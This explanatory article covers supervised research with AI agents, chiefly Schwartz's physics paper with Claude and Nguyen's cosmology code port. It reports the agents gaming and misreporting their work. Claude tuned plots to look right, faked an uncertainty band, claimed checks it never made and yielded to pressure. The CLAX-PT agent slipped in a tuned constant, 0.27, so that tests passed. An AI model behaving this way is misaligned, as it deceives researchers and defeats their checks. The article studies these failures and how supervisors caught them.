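# Research done with AI models under human supervision

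## What supervised research with AI models involves

In supervised research with AI models, a researcher hands part of a project to a language model, then checks and corrects its work, usually over many rounds. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The researcher may hand over a single figure or a whole chain of experiments, but still decides what question to study and is responsible for the result.

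Most scientists who use AI models still work with them in conversation, one small step at a time. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which the researcher writes down the objective, leaves the model to work for hours or days, and checks on it occasionally. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends this for well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria, such as converting old Fortran code to a modern language. Much research has neither a fixed scope nor clear success criteria, and it is harder to supervise.

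### Agents, sessions and notes

A language model on its own can only return text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, write and run code, and act on the results. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it and adds the output to the text the model is working from, and the model writes the next command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files without being told which ones to open, edits them and runs the tests again.

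Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in its context window, which includes instructions, conversation, opened files, command output and the response it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions, such as a rule given hours earlier never to edit the raw data.

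A session is one continuous run of an agent. Each session starts with a fresh context window, so the agent has no access to work from earlier sessions unless a file supplies it. People therefore keep standing instructions in a file, which in Claude Code is called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's glossary for the product, Claude Code loads that file at the start of every session and reads it again after the conversation is summarized. People also keep a progress log. Mishra-Sharma recommends recording the current status, finished tasks, known limitations and failed approaches, with the reason each one failed. Without a record of the failures, later sessions will try the same approaches again.

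Notes contain only what somebody wrote down. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, points out in *You and Your Research Agent* that much of what a good collaborator knows is in old chat threads, ideas tried and dropped long ago, and intuitions built up over weeks of talk. Goodfire considers agents' lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation that even the best instruction file does not fix.

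### One round of the work

In an invented example, a researcher has used a 2019 survey to estimate how much hourly wages rise with schooling. She fitted a regression line to the logarithm of wages against years of schooling and got a slope of 0.080, or roughly 8% more pay per extra year. Now she wants to repeat the estimate with the 2024 survey.

In the planning stage, the researcher decides that answering the question requires new data with the same age range and variables as her earlier analysis. The agent reads her old code and lists what it leaves unclear, such as which survey weights to apply, and she settles those points.

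In the **brief**, the researcher writes down where the files are, what must stay fixed, and what counts as finished, which here is a table with the slope, its standard error and the number of people. She also asks for a reference test, which compares the agent's output with an answer she already trusts. The agent must re-run the 2019 analysis and get 0.080 before it opens the new data. The agent may help draft the brief, but she approves it.

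The agent writes and runs the script, fixes an error caused by a renamed column, and fits the line. The researcher can watch the commands as they run or do something else.

The agent reports that the 2019 figure reproduces exactly and that the 2024 slope is 0.031, which would mean that the return to schooling has more than halved in five years. The researcher checks the row counts. The script dropped 800 of the 10,000 people in the 2019 data because they had given no wage, but none of the 10,400 in the 2024 data. The survey agency had started to record refusals as 99999, and the script treated that code as an hourly wage. People with little schooling refused more often, so the false wages lowered the estimated slope. The test against the 2019 figure could not have caught this error, because the 2019 file contains no such code.

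**Correction.** She tells the agent to treat 99999 as missing and to look for similar codes. This is an intervention, which is anything a human does during a task that changes the agent's course, such as making a correction, giving a hint or rejecting a result. Reading along without comment is not an intervention. The agent reruns the analysis, now with 9,500 people, and gets a slope of 0.074.

The agent logs the final numbers, the script that produced them, and the 99999 episode. She reads the entry and copies its general lesson into the standing instructions: compare dropped rows with the previous survey. Some products do part of this record-keeping automatically. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Science, the research tool stores the code, conversation and software environment behind each version of a saved file.

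One empirical AI researcher, working mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, settled on units of about this size through trial and error. Each unit ends in a short write-up of one headline result, complete enough that a reader who knows nothing about the experiment can follow it months later. The researcher supplies context, the agent runs the whole experiment, and the researcher then reviews the work. Reviewing takes the most time. To shorten it, the researcher asks for reports that give the result first, then enough method to understand it, then the interpretation. For a complicated experiment, the researcher also asks for a single file that reproduces the main effect and reads it in full.

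This researcher checks exploratory results quickly for major mistakes and verifies them fully only when later work depends on them. The researcher occasionally has an agent review old transcripts for wasted effort, and the findings help shape new tools. The researcher also runs several sessions in parallel, but finds constant switching between them tiring and sees no need to keep every agent busy. These are one person's habits and are not based on measurements.

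### The supervisor's share of the work

Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control predates language models and grew out of systems like aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. It has five stages: the supervisor plans, teaches (turns the plan into commands the machine can execute), monitors, intervenes where necessary, and learns for next time. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked how supervision changes when the machine works out for itself how to do the job.

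They observed 19 developers, all with at least three years of professional or graduate research experience, who each brought a task from a project of their own and worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Each participant then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The team built a first version of the framework from eight sessions and tested it against the other eleven, which cost it one stage and gained it one loop. The result has seven stages:

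| Stage | What the supervisor does | Relation to Sheridan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria, often over several drafts | Takes in the first round of teaching, since a plan in plain language already instructs the agent |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's commands and reasoning as it works | Much the same |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | New |
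| Review | Compares the finished work with the intent | Formerly part of monitoring |
| Teach | Prompts again to correct what the review found | Only the corrective half remains |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Formerly part of intervening |
| Update Assets | Writes lessons into files for later tasks (optional) | Replaces learning in the supervisor's head |

In the wage example, checking the row counts is Review, sending the message about 99999 is Teach, and adding the new standing instruction is Update Assets. After Teach, the supervisor goes back to Monitor or Wait and then to Review, repeating the loop until satisfied. After Manual Fix, the supervisor returns directly to Review. Participants chose Manual Fix when the change was small or when explaining it would take longer than making it.

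Park and colleagues applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads about coding agents, with 12,912 comments, from the summer of 2026. In the first 30 threads they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 were about Review and 73 about Monitor. These counts reflect what people find worth posting about rather than how many hours they spend on each stage, and the team had picked the threads in which a language model flagged the most passages on supervision.

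Three problems came up repeatedly in the discussions. Agents drift from the intent by widening the scope or changing the criteria along the way, and repeated corrections can add to the drift. Code that works may still be repetitive or hard to maintain. Developers also lose their grasp of a system they did not write, so some still do the tricky parts by hand.

Their main remedy is to plan more carefully and specify when the task is finished ("done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes"). They also give some of the reviewing to other agents, preferably from a different company, because they expect those agents to have different blind spots. When they keep having to make the same correction, they put it in a file or, better, a hook, which is code that runs automatically at a fixed point. Hooks are better because they still run as the context window fills up, when the model may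 follow written instructions less reliably.

The study did not measure outcomes, so it does not show whether any of this improves the work. Participants saw Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which may explain some of the resemblance. Nearly all the tasks were software tasks, but Park and colleagues think the stages may also apply to research and other knowledge work, where goals are vaguer and outputs often can't be tested mechanically.

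### Agents that build and agents that experiment

Goodfire distinguishes between developer agents and experimenter agents. Developer agents produce software that should be efficient, robust and maintainable, while experimenter agents produce completed experiments whose conclusions should be valid and informative. Most agents available when Goodfire wrote were developer agents. There is far more public data on building software than on running good experiments, more customers want software, and the usual benchmarks test software development.

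A developer agent can run the test suite and keep editing until everything passes. Experiments have no equivalent test for whether to accept a null result or try two more approaches, or whether 100% accuracy is a discovery or a bug. Researchers learn to judge this over years, and Goodfire found that the 2025 models it used, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, lacked this judgment.

The agents' mistakes tended to make results look better than they were. An agent that couldn't access a dataset might generate synthetic data and plot the trend it expected to see. In a write-up, it might present an F1 score of 0.5 (a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1) as "meaningful signal", or dwell on the one input in a hundred that worked. Goodfire expected many of these behaviours to fade as models improved, and the examples are old enough that some may have. The lack of a test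 suite is less likely to fade, since it comes from the nature of the work. Using a second model as a critic was a partial remedy. For example, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the transcripts of a session.

Experiments also have some advantages for the supervisor. Several agents building the same feature get in each other's way, whereas several agents working on the same open question may try different approaches. If they agree, Goodfire counts that as replication, though it is probably weak replication if they all run on the same model. Goodfire also argues that unreviewed experiments do less harm than unreviewed software. If nobody understands a piece of software, its owners have to rely on agents to change it, while an unread experiment creates no such dependence. That seems right only until someone builds on the result. Delaying a full check until later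 work depends on a finding has the same weakness, because somebody has to notice when that happens.

### Phases of research, and what can be checked

Deciding which parts of research to hand over requires dividing it into smaller tasks. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this for AI research. It is modelled on O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations, and sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In the wage example, these would be choosing the question, specifying the regression, writing the script, executing it, interpreting the slope and writing up the result. The phases involve more work at an AI company, where "run" alone covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping big computer clusters working and keeping deployed models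 available to users.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). At 2, the AI assists while the human leads most of the work and reviews everything; at 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction; at 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and the human supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI assigned the ratings itself and calls the method quite subjective. The list also describes how people do AI research today, and Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might make progress in a quite different way. For now, when a benchmark score or success rate rises, readers can use the list to see which parts of the job the improvement covers.

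Across the phases, tasks also differ in how easy they are to check. Some have a quick, agreed method for telling a right answer from a wrong one. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's chemical measurements, with a two-sentence prompt, and compared its answers with the laboratory's own analysis, which anyone with the laboratory's report could do in a minute. The hydrogen counts matched, and the two purity figures were 96.4% and 96.33%.

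Some tasks are hard to check. One example from Epoch AI's list is deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, which means spending far more computing power on a particular way of refining a model after its initial training. Epoch AI classes this as a task that needs "taste". Experts can disagree about the decision beforehand, the evidence comes in after the money is spent, and even then nobody sees what the alternative would have produced.

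A task can also look easier to check than it is. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an agent, and that the agent writes the tests along with the code. Such tests are not independent evidence, and the user also has to check whether they capture the intent. If the agent in the wage example had written its own test of the 2024 data, it could easily have assumed that 99999 was a wage there too, and the test would have passed.

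## A physicist supervises a model through a full research paper

When no test can settle whether a result is right, an expert who could have worked it out alone may have to check it. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, did this for two weeks in December 2025. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) recounts how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation, from the first plan to the finished paper. The paper came out on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic published his account on its website in March.

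### The problem

When an electron and a positron annihilate in a collider, their energy comes out as a spray of particles. The C-parameter describes the shape of that spray with a single number. It is 0 for two narrow jets moving in opposite directions and 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions.

Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, predicts how often each value occurs. Physicists can't solve the theory exactly, so they calculate the prediction as a series of ever smaller corrections. The first term describes three outgoing particles. Three particles can reach at most C = 3/4, which happens when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120° to each other, like the star in the Mercedes logo. The first-order curve therefore has a finite height just below 3/4 and drops to zero just above it. (Schwartz's account calls this a kink, but it is a step. Related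 measures of shape have a kink.)

The second term allows a fourth particle, so values above 3/4 become possible. There the prediction contains ln²c and ln c, where c is proportional to the distance above 3/4. As c shrinks to zero, the prediction rises to infinity, which no real distribution does. Similar logarithms appear in every later term of the series. Resummation adds up the largest logarithms from all the terms, which turns the spike into a smooth slope called a Sudakov shoulder.

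The physicists Catani and Webber described the problem in 1997. Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Sudakov Shoulder Resummation for Thrust and Heavy Jet Mass*, worked out a modern treatment of it for two related measures of shape. Nobody had yet done the same for the C-parameter, and Schwartz was confident he could do it himself.

Schwartz chose the kind of project that second-year graduate students in theory get at Harvard. These projects are well defined and bound to succeed, and they often follow up on earlier work, so the adviser can check each step and see where a student has gone wrong. Schwartz reasoned that a model that failed at such a project would certainly fail at the open-ended ones that come later. He could also check the work better than most people who supervise an agent, because he had helped invent the method the model was extending.

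### The set-up

Schwartz first gave all the frontier models a single prompt asking for the whole paper, and they all failed. He then looked for a series of prompts that would get a model to produce it. Under the rules, he could only send text prompts to Claude Code. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 if those had also come from text prompts alone.

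Schwartz asked all three models for a plan, had them merge the best parts, and had Claude break the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude Code then worked through the tasks one by one, writing each result to its own file and adding a summary file for each stage. Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, for example, is Claude's review of the 2022 paper, and *Task 1.2* is its review of Catani and Webber. Before starting a new task, the agent read its earlier summary. Schwartz found this tree of files very helpful because the models work better when they can look material up than when they have to hold it in context.

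The first pass through the seven stages took about two and a half hours. The whole project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts, about 36 million tokens and about 40 hours of processor time for simulations. Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours on it. He also counts 51,248 messages, or about 15 for every minute he spent, so most must have been the agent's own steps.

### The errors and how Schwartz found them

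The first errors were easy to see. After finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, Claude said it was ready for the second. Schwartz pointed out the other seven, and it went back to them. In the second stage, Claude crashed, lost its context, and tried to merge two tasks into one. Schwartz told it to do one task at a time, write the summary, and wait for him to look at it before continuing. When the writing began, Claude's drafts left out results it had already obtained, so before each new section he had it go through the task files one by one. That review often turned up formulas in the paper that did not match Claude's own notes.

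By 22 December the draft looked professional and the plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". He looked further and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the mistakes that made them disagree. Most of those mistakes were minor, and Claude could fix them once he had challenged it. After a couple more days, Claude found nothing new when Schwartz asked it to double-check.

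The paper was still wrong in at least two places. One was the plot of the final prediction with its uncertainty band. A resummed prediction depends on three energy scales that the physicist has to choose, called the hard, jet and soft scales. Physicists usually estimate the uncertainty by varying all three within a conventional range and seeing how far the curve moves. Schwartz had asked for this, but Claude judged the variations of the hard scale too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve because it was not smooth enough. Schwartz writes that the plots were "too good", but he doesn't describe how he uncovered the changes, and he gives no single prompt that repaired them. He responded by checking every step himself from then on.

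The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), varies the hard scale between half and twice its central value, along with three other settings. Its uncertainty band is the outer edge of the results from up to 495 combinations, and extends about 15–20% either way near the shoulder. According to Schwartz, the correct plot looks similar to the faked one, so nobody could have caught the problem from the plot alone.

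#### The wrong formula at the start

The other error was in the factorization formula, on which the rest of the paper depends. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately: a hard function for the event that creates the three jets, a jet function for the narrow spray inside each jet, and a soft function for low-energy radiation between the jets.

The draft of 22 December survives as Schwartz (2025), *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation*, and the mistake in it is easy to find with hindsight. Claude listed the jet functions among the things that transfer directly from the 2022 paper, and concluded that only the soft function needed a new calculation. For the measures in the 2022 paper, a jet contributes only through its mass. For the C-parameter, the direction in which the jet splits also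 matters, and the draft left this out. A jet that splits within the plane of the three jets adds nothing to c at leading order, while one that splits at right angles to the plane adds the most. In the final paper, the contribution is 12 sin²φ · m²/Q², where m is the mass of the jet, Q the total energy and φ the angle between the splitting and the plane.

Schwartz did not spot the error right away either, because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm that it was the source of the problem. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to "derive and calculate a new jet function from first principles". Claude did so, corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it.

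Comparing the two versions shows why an earlier check had missed the error. Claude had run EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates these collisions, and the draft cites the agreement with it as support. But the draft and the final paper predict the same coefficients for ln²c and ln c, because the final paper's soft function exactly cancels the extra ln 3 terms that the correct jet functions bring in. So the draft did agree with the simulation, but this was no evidence that its jet functions were correct. The reference test in the wage example had the same weakness.

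#### Verification that verified nothing

Schwartz's most persistent complaint is that Claude reported checks it had not made. When he asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to the known result at low order, it kept producing documents with coefficients found nowhere in the paper. After he objected, Claude admitted that the coefficients had been "constructed to satisfy" the condition they were supposed to test.

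Schwartz's December draft contains errors that a reader can check with school algebra. The final prediction must not depend on an arbitrary scale that appears in its separate parts, and one section tries to show that this dependence cancels. The calculation involves three logarithms, which can be written as L, L − ln c and L − 2 ln c. Claude first subtracted the second and third terms from the first, then changed the sign of the third in the next step and set the result equal to zero, but neither version is zero. The sum would be zero if the middle term, which comes from the jets, were subtracted twice, as it is in the final paper.

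The draft's abstract also reports a "direct calculation" of one quantity in the soft function that agrees with the value required by the same kind of consistency condition. But that condition used the wrong jet functions, and the final paper gives a different expression for the quantity. A calculation that agrees with a wrong value is worse than no calculation, because it makes readers less likely to check again.

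Other cases followed the same pattern. In one version, Claude asserted how soft radiation changes C without deriving it, and got a different answer when Schwartz made it start from scratch. In another, it replaced a formula in the code with a simpler one that agreed with the expected limit by construction, and the two of them spent hours debugging before they discovered the substitution.

One of Schwartz's remedies was to ask Claude bluntly whether it had honestly checked everything, or to tell it to go through the work line by line. Another was a rule in the standing instructions that forbade skipping steps with phrases such as "for consistency" and required Claude to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. The rule helped a little, but not enough. Naming a specific check that is standard in the field and having Claude carry it out worked better. Each of these checks revealed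 some errors in the equations or the code. Claude had not known which checks to use, but once Schwartz named one, even briefly and rudely, Claude did it in around five minutes, while a student who didn't know how to do it might have needed two weeks.

He describes all this as faking and cheating. Those words imply an intention that the record can't establish, but nearly every error made the paper look more finished than it was. Goodfire saw the same tendency in its experiments, and the section on alignment research covers a more general account of overselling by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

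### When three models agree

For the last round of checking, Schwartz had Claude write out each calculation in much more detail than the paper needed, and gave the result to GPT and Gemini. He took agreement among all three as a good sign. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, a solution Claude then used.

Even so, when he checked the work himself, he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. His example was the routine step of removing the infinite quantities that calculations of this kind produce. Physicists do this by a fixed convention, and the most common one, MS-bar, also removes certain constants that come with the infinities, including a log(4π). None of the models seemed able to apply MS-bar correctly, and they couldn't sort out a leftover log(4π).

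Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they tend to miss different errors. Suppose that each of three models overlooks one error in five. All three will overlook the same error less than 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they always overlook the same errors, in which case the second and third models add nothing. Schwartz's case lies between these extremes, but he did not count the errors that the models caught or the ones they shared, so we can't calculate a rate from it. The section on measuring reliability has statistics from larger tests.

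There are reasons to expect some overlap. The three models have presumably learned from many of the same textbooks and papers. GPT and Gemini were also reading a derivation that Claude had written, and someone who follows a plausible argument step by step can miss what it leaves out. Having them derive the result without seeing Claude's version would have been a stronger test, though it would probably have failed too if none of them could handle a convention.

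I think Schwartz could use disagreement to decide where to look, but he couldn't rely on agreement as a reason to stop looking.

### What the model did well and badly

Schwartz was impressed by how much work Claude could sustain, including 110 drafts and hundreds of plots made only to find errors. It was good at basic calculus and algebra, such as setting up integrals and changing variables. It wrote working code in Python, Fortran and Mathematica, ran fits and statistical analyses, and suggested ways to test whether theory and simulation agreed. It also combined results from several papers well, although he advises having it check every entry in the bibliography.

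Claude was bad at keeping to an unusual convention and kept going back to the textbook definition, even after writing the right one down. It handled only small steps and easily lost sight of the goal. Its prose was choppy, and its plots needed constant instructions about labels and fonts, though the physicist found these painless to give. The draft also filled up with what he calls zombie sections, old passages that Claude had forgotten about.

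Claude also tended to stop as soon as it had found one error, so Schwartz repeated "Check again" until it found nothing new. But if he pressed it hard on a point, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. Asking again can therefore uncover a real error or lead Claude to admit to one that doesn't exist, and the supervisor has to know enough to tell which. A check that finds no errors is also weak evidence that the work is correct, because Claude had already reached that point while the uncertainty band was fake and the factorization formula was wrong.

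Overall, Schwartz judges that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at the level of a second-year graduate student. He adds that no such student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. He also thinks the same approach would have failed three months earlier, so the list, which describes one model in one month, may no longer hold in full.

### The tenfold speed-up

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a graduate student. It took two weeks, and he concludes that Claude accelerated his research tenfold.

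Three to five months is roughly 6 to 11 times as long as two weeks, so a tenfold speedup is near the top of his own range. Both of the longer figures are guesses about work that nobody did. Neither Schwartz nor anyone of similar ability did a matching problem without AI for comparison, and he made the estimate after he knew how the experiment had turned out. He had also picked a problem that suited the model, on a subject he knew extremely well, which favored a larger speedup. His rules had the opposite effect, since he could probably have gone faster if he had been allowed to fix a formula by hand.

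The comparison with a student confuses how long a project takes with how many hours the adviser spends on it. An adviser who meets a student for an hour a week over a year spends about 50 hours on the project, the same as Schwartz spent on Claude. If a student would have needed that much supervision, using Claude produced the paper much sooner but took about as much of Schwartz's time, and no student learned how to do the calculation.

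Bernstein (2026), in *AI*, warmly recommends the essay and thinks it matches his own experience, but he puts his gain at a factor of three. Both figures are self-estimates, so I conclude from them only that experienced users can feel a large gain on suitable work.

### Responses and follow-up

The published response is mostly about what the case means for physics and physicists, and much less about the calculation. Duraisamy (2026) calls the case a tipping point and writes that he confirmed the new factorization theorem with colleagues in physics, but does not describe what they checked. He stresses that Schwartz sat with the model and directed it rather than building an autonomous system. Anthropic (2026) similarly describes Claude as carrying out calculations under close human supervision, and contrasts this with a later physics result in which GPT-5.2 came up with a formula that the human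 authors had not found.

The physicist Douglas Natelson is more reserved in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (Natelson, 2026). He accepts that the tools speed up some kinds of work, but notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", because his essay appeared on Anthropic's own site and urges readers to buy a subscription. A colleague of Natelson's had tried the tools on little-explored problems in higher dimensions and found them much less effective. Natelson also objects that university research exists partly to train people. In the comments, one reader asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked. Schwartz describes how he chose this problem but gives no count of other attempts, and he says that most of his more ambitious projects since then fail.

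Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports a disagreement about who will choose research questions, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in March. Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is still entirely a human skill. Schwartz's own project fits Ginsberg's view of the present, because Schwartz chose the question, and he concedes in his essay that models lack the taste to tell which ideas are promising.

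None of these responses identifies an error in the published physics. A small inconsistency of the kind Schwartz spent days removing did survive into the final paper. For one product of two jet directions, the main text gives 3 and the appendix gives 3/2, which is the value that follows from the paper's definitions. The mistake seems harmless, since the detailed calculation is in the appendix and uses the right value.

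The December draft named Claude as second author. The preprint server that hosts the paper doesn't allow this, on the grounds that a model can't take responsibility, so in the published version Schwartz credits Claude with all the calculations and takes full responsibility for the content. He reports that other physicists are using the result and that a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data. That comparison may not settle much soon, because existing data are sparse above C = 3/4. According to the paper, future colliders could provide a precise test.

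## Scientific software checked against a reference program

Schwartz had to check Claude's physics himself because nobody had worked out the answer before. Much scientific programming is easier to check. A laboratory that wants an old program rewritten in a faster language already trusts the old program's answers, so an agent can repeatedly test the new program against them without asking anyone. This saves the expert a lot of work, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs.

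### A cosmology program in 57 sessions

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) documents one such project in detail. Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus models over 12 work days and 57 sessions. The agent built CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that predict how strongly galaxies cluster at different scales. An established program, CLASS-PT, already does this. The new version is differentiable, so it can also calculate how its predictions change with each input, which makes fitting them to data much faster.

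CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, a program for calculating the afterglow of the Big Bang that Mishra-Sharma had Claude Opus 4.6 write in a few days. He isn't a specialist in that calculation, and he noticed that Claude spent hours on bugs a cosmologist would have spotted at once. For a while, Claude also tested its code with only one set of cosmological parameters (numbers such as the density of matter).

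Nguyen set up the supervision before any code existed, beginning with the tests, so the agent always had correct output to compare against. A changelog carried results from one session to the next. Tests printed at most 20 lines to save space in the context window. When a bug had several plausible causes, Nguyen ran parallel sessions to investigate them. He took most of this from Carlini's project at Anthropic, in which parallel agents wrote a C compiler. He also added two rules of his own. The agent had to test at several sets of cosmological parameters, and it could not use fudge factors, meaning numbers tuned to make a test pass.

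Nguyen logged 15 issues. By his count, the agent resolved ten of them alone, mostly errors in transcribing the reference program. In one case, it had stored a matrix by rows instead of by columns. When a test failed, the agent compared the two programs' intermediate results until it found where they first differed, then corrected that line. Nguyen sped up two more fixes by noticing that a quantity had the wrong overall size, which tests of a curve's shape could not reveal. The remaining three issues needed his judgement.

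These counts are rough. The log doesn't record who proposed each fix, so the split is based on Nguyen's memory and a review by the agent. His appendix marks eleven events as autonomous rather than ten, and in one of them the agent introduced a fudge factor. He also says a reader could reasonably count 13 issues instead of 15.

The finished program stays within 0.31% of CLASS-PT on the simplest outputs and within 1.43% on the hardest, for one standard set of parameters.

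### Thirty-three sessions inside the wrong design

After 24 sessions, the agent had got the simplest outputs right. It then spent 33 sessions on the other six, which were off by 8% to 86%.

Those six account for how astronomers measure distance. Astronomers infer it from redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, but a galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes its redshift. This distorts maps of galaxies only along the line of sight, so the prediction depends on both the scale, written as k, and μ, the cosine of the angle to the line of sight. Cosmologists summarize the dependence on angle with three weighted averages over μ, called the monopole, quadrupole and hexadecapole. CLAX-PT calculates all three for both matter and galaxies.

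Sound waves in the early universe left a ripple in the clustering, and large-scale flows of matter have since blurred it. Programs model the blurring by multiplying the ripple by exp(−k²Σ²), where Σ² sets the strength of the blurring. The agent's design assumed that Σ² is the same in every direction. The exponential then contains no μ, so the averages over angle involve only polynomials, and a programmer can work them out once and store them as a table of coefficients.

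But motion along the line of sight adds to the blurring. The correct expression is

Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σᵥ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

where f is the rate at which structure grows and the two σ terms measure how far matter has moved. Across the line of sight (μ = 0) this gives σᵥ², and along it (μ = 1) it gives (1 + f)²σᵥ². If f is about 0.7, a reasonable value for the epoch in question, Σ² is nearly three times as large along the line of sight as across it. The exponential now has to stay inside the average over μ, and the result varies with k in a way that no fixed table of coefficients can reproduce.

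The agent kept adjusting the table anyway. It changed coefficients, added angular terms and swapped integration rules, but each change that improved one output made another worse. It already had the information it needed to do better. In the first sessions, it had surveyed the CLASS-PT source code without being asked and found two code paths, one with equal blurring in all directions and one with the full expression. It chose the simpler path, which was reasonable at the time because the other handles a geometric distortion that the tests did not include, but it never reconsidered that choice.

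Nguyen first gave the agent a general prompt, saying that "the current architecture may be the wrong frame" and asking it to consider whether its tables could represent the physics at all. The agent defended its design and kept adjusting coefficients. He then named the missing idea, blurring that depends on direction, and the agent recognized that the second code path was the relevant one. At his suggestion, it dropped the tables, calculated the full prediction at a set of angles and averaged the results numerically. This took one session. The errors fell to 1–2%, and four of the six outputs passed.

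Nguyen concludes that the agent could improve a solution within a given design but couldn't ask whether the design was right. (The section on agents left alone with open questions has other examples of agents that fail to backtrack.) A narrower explanation is also possible, because he never tried pointing the agent to the other code path without explaining the physics, and he acknowledges that this might have been enough.

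The stall also seems to have been shorter than 33 sessions suggests. In the appendix, the last of the early bugs is dated 4 April 2026 and the redesign 8 April. Nguyen had chosen to step in only after several sessions without progress, so part of the delay came from how he supervised.

### The constant 0.27

After the redesign, two quadrupoles were still off by 1–2%. The agent traced the error to the leading term of the prediction:

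P = P_smooth + exp(−Σ²k²)(1 + Σ²k²)P_ripple

It multiplied the correction in brackets by an adjustable number α, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought the largest error in all nine outputs below 1%. It committed the change with every test passing.

Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it had no derivation for α and that α appeared nowhere in the reference program. With α set to 0, some of the simplest outputs, which had been correct for more than 30 sessions, were wrong by more than 1%. The quadrupoles failed with the correction at full strength and the simple outputs failed without it, so 0.27 was a compromise at which everything narrowly passed.

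Nguyen had already identified the real cause, which was that the leading term still used equal blurring in all directions. Moving the term inside the loop over angles took three lines of code, and all nine outputs then passed without a tuned number. The wrong fix had stayed in place for 50 minutes. Claude had done something similar when it adjusted plots for Schwartz, but that result had not passed any test.

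The tests missed the constant because the agent had chosen it to pass them. The suite compared nine outputs at hundreds of scales, but only at one setting, so passing it was little evidence that the program was correct at other settings. Similarly, a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 3.4 correctly converts 20°C to 68°F, but it converts 30°C to 102°F instead of 86°F. A more precise test at 20°C would not reveal the mistake.

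### How the three safeguards worked

Nguyen calls three practices critical for catching what the reference tests missed: varied parameter points, shared changelogs and the rule against fudge factors. He reports that some worked better than others.

Testing at varied parameter points should expose a constant like 0.27, because the true blurring changes with the cosmological parameters and the constant doesn't. A second temperature exposes the bad conversion in the same way. But Nguyen writes that such tests were running from the start and did not catch the constant. He doesn't explain why. The tests may have allowed too much error for the points they used. At 20.2° the bad conversion is wrong by less than half a percent, so a test that allows 1% would accept it. The test points have to be far enough apart for a wrong rule to exceed the permitted error. Nguyen also states that the predictions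 would have been wrong with other parameters. This follows from the theory, but he gives no figure for the error and doesn't report measuring it.

The changelog stopped later sessions from repeating work. For example, the agent fixed a bug in the spacing of a grid on the third day and never investigated it again. But during the stall, the changelog made the work seem to be going better than it was, because every entry recorded a new attempt and none contradicted another. The error figure revealed the problem because it had stopped falling. Nguyen now recommends that a person step in after about five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which he thinks would have ended the stall around session 30 instead of session 56.

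The agent's instructions prohibited fudge factors from the first day, but it broke this rule without noticing. It described α as a free parameter in an existing formula, which was plausible because the same calculation contains legitimate free parameters that represent known physical effects. A ban on all adjustable numbers would exclude those too. Nguyen instead proposes two routine checks before any new number enters the code. The agent must identify where the number appears in the reference program or the theory, and a script must rerun the tests with the number set to its extreme values. He caught 0.27 by doing both checks by hand.

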